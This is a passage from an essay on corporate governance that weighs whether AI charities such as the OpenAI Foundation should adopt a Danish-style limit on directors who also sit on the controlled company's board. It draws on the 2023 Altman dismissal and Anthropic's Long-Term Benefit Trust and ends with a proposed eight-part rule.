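Separate boards cannot remove this conflict, because every foundation director faces it, whether or not they also sit on the company's board. If the foundation delays a model and the company loses $10 billion in value as a result, the foundation's 26 percent stake falls by $2.6 billion, money the foundation could have spent on medical research.

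At the clothing company Patagonia, a nonprofit receives the profits and a separate trust controls the company. This structure avoids the problem, although Eldar and Ørberg explain that it exists for tax reasons. An AI company could separate profits from control in the same way, and a limit on overlap would then apply to the body with control.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. At the time, the nonprofit's board governed the company directly, so there was no separate company board for it to overlap with. Three of its six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

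If all three executives count as overlapping directors, they held three of the six seats on OpenAI's board, exceeding the Danish limit of two. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the three outsiders needed an executive to join them, and Sutskever did. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) refers to reports that he and other directors had been worried about how quickly Altman was commercialising OpenAI's technology. Under the Danish limit, the board would have had at least four outsiders, enough to dismiss Altman without an executive's vote.

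The directors' votes were not enough to keep Altman out. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) calls the outcome "a victory of the capitalists over the catastrophists", insofar as the dispute was about the existential risk from AI.

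Having a majority of members without company posts therefore gives a board the legal power to act, but its decision may not last if employees and investors refuse to accept it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation was in a much better position when it replaced most of its company's board in 2025. A departing chair could not take the company's patents and factories to a competitor, and the foundation and the other shareholders both wanted a commercial recovery. At an AI company, much of the value lies in what a few hundred people know, and rivals would hire most of them immediately.

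The dismissal is not good evidence for overlapping boards either. The directors gave employees very little explanation and had not lined up a successor the staff would accept. Better preparation might have helped, whatever other posts the directors held. Since OpenAI had only one board, the episode also cannot show how two separate boards would have handled the dispute.

### Supervision by attorneys general

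In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities alongside their many other duties. They usually have to negotiate or go to court, whereas the Danish Business Authority can itself remove an unfit director or refuse a change to the charter. The European Law Institute wants the authorities that supervise foundations with companies to have business competence. To supervise an AI charity, they would also need some technical competence, or the money to hire experts.

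The attorneys general of California and Delaware nevertheless obtained a binding minimum number of foundation directors without company seats, which the Danish authority could not have ordered. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, lawyers for the two states argued that OpenAI's public mission had to survive the restructuring. The states had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed them not to object. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* notes that part of a $40 billion investment by SoftBank depended on the restructuring or a similar change, so a long legal dispute would have been very expensive.

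The states have now lost most of that leverage. They can enforce the terms they agreed to, but would have difficulty adding new ones without OpenAI's consent. An AI charity that never restructures might not have to negotiate with an attorney general.

The lack of a specialised authority in the US is less of a problem for recommendation 2.3.5 than it first appears, because the Danish authority can enforce only the duty to report on overlap, not the limit on it. If US charities had such a reporting duty, an attorney general could enforce it.

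### What could carry the rule

No general governance code requires US charities to either comply or explain why they haven't. The rule on overlap would therefore need another legal basis, and there are at least four candidates.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bylaws | One charity | Usually its own board | Overlapping directors can vote to repeal the rule |
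| Agreement with an attorney general | One charity | The charity and the state together | Needs an occasion to negotiate |
| Statute | All charities it covers | The legislature | Slow to pass and to correct |
| Question on the yearly tax return | All charities that complete the full return | The tax authority | Reveals overlap but does not limit it |

Bylaws are the quickest way to adopt the rule, but a board that writes its own rule can exempt itself, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did when its chair also became chair of the company board. An AI charity could make this harder by requiring any change to the rule to have the consent of the attorney general or of a majority of the directors who hold no company post.

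Congress could apply a test to public charities that control large companies similar to the one in section 4943(g), which requires private foundations that own a whole business to have a majority of unconnected directors. Eldar and Ørberg criticise US law for restricting private foundations severely while letting other nonprofits control businesses with few safeguards against the influence of outside investors. Congress would need to allow time to fill vacant seats, so that a single resignation did not put a charity in breach.

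Treating the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation would be the wrong way to pursue the same aim. Under that classification, whose consequences Aprill examines, the limit on business holdings could force the foundation to sell part of its stake, which would not separate the boards.

The tax return comes closest to the Danish system. Charities already report on it how many of their directors are independent. The tax authority could also ask how many directors hold posts at a company the charity controls, and leave space for an explanation. This would add little work, and outsiders could compare the answers from year to year.

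Securities law can also force disclosure when a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects most of its board. On 7 October 2026 the agreement governing the trust was still secret, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Less than three weeks later Anthropic had published the agreement because it had to attach it as an exhibit when filing to list its shares, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

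### Information and staff

A foundation board without company seats has to get its information in other ways, and an AI charity needs it faster than a Danish foundation does. A brewer's strategy can take years to fail, and the board can see some warning in the accounts. The board of an AI charity may have a few days to decide whether the tests of a new model are good enough to justify releasing it.

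Observers such as Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano can solve part of this problem, because they hear what OpenAI's company directors hear. But if management has misunderstood a test result, an observer in the meeting will probably misunderstand it too.

The charity therefore needs its own technical staff, who can test unreleased models and talk to the company's researchers without a manager present. Ten specialists at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, or 0.005 percent of a stake worth $200 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's agreement with California already gives it a right of access to the company's models and staff, so it mainly lacks people to use that right.

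Employees of the charity may also become too close to the company. Hansmann and Thomsen suspected this of foundations' full-time chief executives. The risk is greater if a specialist at the charity hopes to work for the company next, at several times the salary. A waiting period of a year or two before such a move would reduce the risk, but it would also make recruitment harder.

### Directors' money

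A nonprofit may not distribute its surplus to the people who control it, so its directors have less reason to abandon its mission. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this rule the "non-distribution constraint" in 1980, and Eldar and Ørberg treat it as the main reason to expect a nonprofit owner to keep to its mission.

However, the constraint applies only to the charity's own money. If a charity director also sits on the company board, the company can pay them in fees and shares. If a director holds $5 million in company shares and delaying a new model would lower the share price by 10 percent, voting for the delay would cost that director $500,000. The Danish Committee only advises against pay in shares, but an AI charity should ban it because the sums could be much larger and the charity may have to take decisions that lower the share price.

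Eldar and Ørberg also argue that reforms should concentrate on independence from investors with an economic interest in the company, rather than from founders and donors. Recommendation 2.3.5 does not cover such investors. A Microsoft executive could join the OpenAI Foundation's board without counting as an overlapping director, as long as he or she had no post at OpenAI's company.

### Outside investors and speed

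Investors in Novo Nordisk or Carlsberg buy shares in a company that already earns enough to finance most of its own growth. AI companies have needed enormous amounts of new capital, so investors can set conditions before they invest, as SoftBank did in 2025. In March 2024, Microsoft had a 49 percent stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm and rights to up to 75 percent of its profits, according to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, but it did not control the nonprofit's board.

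A limit on board overlap does not reduce this kind of influence. It might make capital slightly more expensive if investors think a more independent charity is more likely to block a profitable plan. But investors who demand that the charity never block a plan are asking it to give up the purpose of its control.

Separate boards can also slow decisions, but most decisions don't have to wait, because OpenAI's company board can rent computers and hire executives without the foundation's approval. A deadline for the foundation's answer would limit delays in the few cases that need its approval.

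For safety decisions, it matters more what happens if the foundation does not decide in time. If the company may release a model without a decision, a slow foundation loses control over the release. If the company has to wait, the delay costs it money, and the foundation will come under pressure to approve the model without looking closely. The second risk is easier to manage because the foundation can hire more staff.

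### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic keeps its trust and its company board completely separate. The trust is not a charity and receives no share of the profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for its share offering, the trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

Four of the trust's five seats were occupied when Anthropic filed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the trustees as the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. None of them is among the six directors that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 lists in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch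 report. The overlap is therefore zero of four by the Danish measure.

In the filing, Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested" trustees. This would make it awkward for a trustee to become a company director, since companies commonly pay directors in shares. But the description alone does not ban a trustee from holding both posts, and an unpaid director could have no financial interest and still be too close to the company. The complete separation is clear only from the membership of the two bodies.

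The trust's power over the board is less complete. It chooses four of seven directors, and a special share held by Anthropic's seven co-founders decides the election of the other three. One of the trust's four is a "designated" director. If the trust appoints or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the company's nominating committee can refuse its approval and let the employees vote on the matter, according to 凤凰网. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder who is also Anthropic's president and the chair of its board, sits on this committee, as KSL reports in *Who controls powerful AI?*

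The trust can therefore be sure of only three of the seven seats. If it disagreed with the founders, the employees could decide which side had the majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees would thus have a formal role in a dispute like the one OpenAI's employees settled in 2023 by threatening to leave.

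Vacancies also weaken the trust. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined. By October one of the trust's four board seats was empty, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats. According to loops, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

The trustees also consult Anthropic before choosing their own successors. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They work through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds partly support this view, though a trust could hire people with the technical knowledge its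 members lack.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique written before Anthropic published the trust agreement, raised the possibility that stockholders could override the trust. It also cited OpenAI in warning that power on paper may not match real power.

Full separation is practical, since Anthropic has found well-known people willing to serve on a body with no seats on the company board and no equity. But separation does not make up for that body's limited powers. The OpenAI Foundation has extensive powers, but its board is made up mostly of company directors. A limit on overlap would address this weakness without reducing the foundation's powers.

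### The argument for adopting the rule

The best argument for a Danish limit at an AI charity has five steps:

1. The charity controls the company so that the company will sometimes put its mission before revenue.
2. The company's own directors and executives will not always do this unprompted.
3. The charity's board must therefore be able to overrule them.
4. People seldom vote to overrule a decision they have made themselves.
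5. The directors without company posts therefore need enough votes to act alone.

OpenAI could reject the second step on the grounds that its company directors have legal duties to the mission. But a legal duty to consider the mission does not help directors see their own mistakes. Directors who have approved a safety plan will usually believe that it serves the mission, and the charity's board is most useful when that sincere belief is wrong.

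Sutskever is a counterexample to the fourth step, since he voted to dismiss the chief executive he worked for, though he publicly regretted it three days later. Executives and overlapping directors can act against their company's management, but a charity should not have to depend on them to do so.

There is no good evidence that the rule would make AI safer. The Danish study measured profits, and even for profits the effect of board separation alone was uncertain. Nobody has measured whether separate boards keep companies closer to a mission. The claim about votes is more modest and does not depend on the study, because it follows from counting seats.

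### The argument against

The best argument against the rule starts from what happened in 2023:

1. Control of an AI company depends on information and the cooperation of employees and investors, as well as on votes.
2. Directors who sit on the company board have more information and better relations with these groups.
3. The charity loses some of both if it takes most of its directors off the company board.
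4. It gains little in return, because part-time directors whose charity grows richer with the company will rarely oppose it.
5. The rule therefore makes the charity's control weaker.

The first two steps are largely right. The loss claimed in the third is exaggerated, because five of OpenAI's eleven foundation directors could still sit on the company board under the Danish limit, and others could attend as observers. The Danish profit figures are better for a small overlap than for none. This gives some support to the worry about complete separation, but it also suggests that one or two well-informed people may be enough.

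The fourth step is the hardest to answer. A majority that relies on the company for its information and income could approve everything the company proposes, leaving the charity with separate boards in name only. Kolter testified about delays his safety committee requested, which is some evidence that a director without a vote on the company's board will use the power he has. But this is a single case, and a recent agreement with two states backed the committee.

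But the fourth step is mainly a reason to add rules on staff and money. It does not support leaving nine of the eleven directors on both boards, because those nine face the same financial temptation and have also made the company's decisions. The 2023 dismissal does not support this either. It showed that four votes were not enough, but the board could not have acted at all with three.

The limit seems worth adopting at an AI charity, but copying recommendation 2.3.5 alone would probably change little, because the charity would satisfy it by moving some people from one board to the other.

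### A version for an AI charity

The following rule keeps the Danish idea of a majority and adds what an AI charity would need to use it:

1. On a board of *n* directors, at most ceil(*n/2*) − 2 may have a tie to the company. A director has a tie if he or she sits on the board or in the management of any company the charity controls, or works for a major investor in one. The charity counts every voting director and adds up the ties across all its companies.
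2. The chair of the charity has no such tie.
3. Executives of the company do not sit on the charity's board, but may attend when it invites them.
4. Only directors without ties may serve on the safety committee, vote on whether to halt a release, or change the committee's powers.
5. The charity employs its own executive director, lawyers and technical specialists. They can test unreleased models, and may not join the company until two years after they leave the charity.
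6. Directors of the charity hold no shares or options in the company. Those who sit on its board receive a fixed fee in cash.
7. If the charity does not answer a request about financing within 15 working days, the company may go ahead. If the safety committee has questioned a release, the release waits for its answer.
8. Each year the charity publishes the number and names of directors with ties, how often directors stood aside because of a conflict, and how many releases the committee delayed.

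The limit in the first item is one lower than in Denmark, so the directors without ties have one more vote than they need for a majority. On a board of nine, three directors may have ties, and the other six need five votes. On a board of eleven, four may have ties, and the other seven need six votes. On a board of three or four, no director may have ties, so a small charity would have to rely on observers or appoint more directors.

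The second and third items treat the chair and the chief executive differently from ordinary directors because one person in either post has far more influence than a single vote provides. The chief executive can still sit on the company board. A charity might need its chair to lead the company briefly in a crisis, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation believed it did. The charity could therefore depart from the first two items for up to a year if it published its reasons and an end date. It would need the attorney general's consent to renew the exception.

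The other items would be binding. A charity could put all eight in its bylaws, with a clause allowing only the attorney general to approve changes. The yearly report should give the number of delayed releases even when the details have to stay secret for commercial or security reasons.

The rule would require large changes at OpenAI. Altman would leave the foundation's board and stay on the company's. If someone without ties took his place, the foundation would still have eleven directors, eight of them with company seats. Four of the eight would have to leave the company board, including Bret Taylor if he wanted to remain the foundation's chair. Seven of the eleven would then hold no company post, and they would satisfy the first item if none of them worked for a major investor.

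The company board would shrink from nine members to five, and the foundation could fill the empty seats with directors from outside its own board. It already has the power to do this. But nine of the eleven people who would vote on the change sit on both boards, so it would probably require pressure from the attorneys general.
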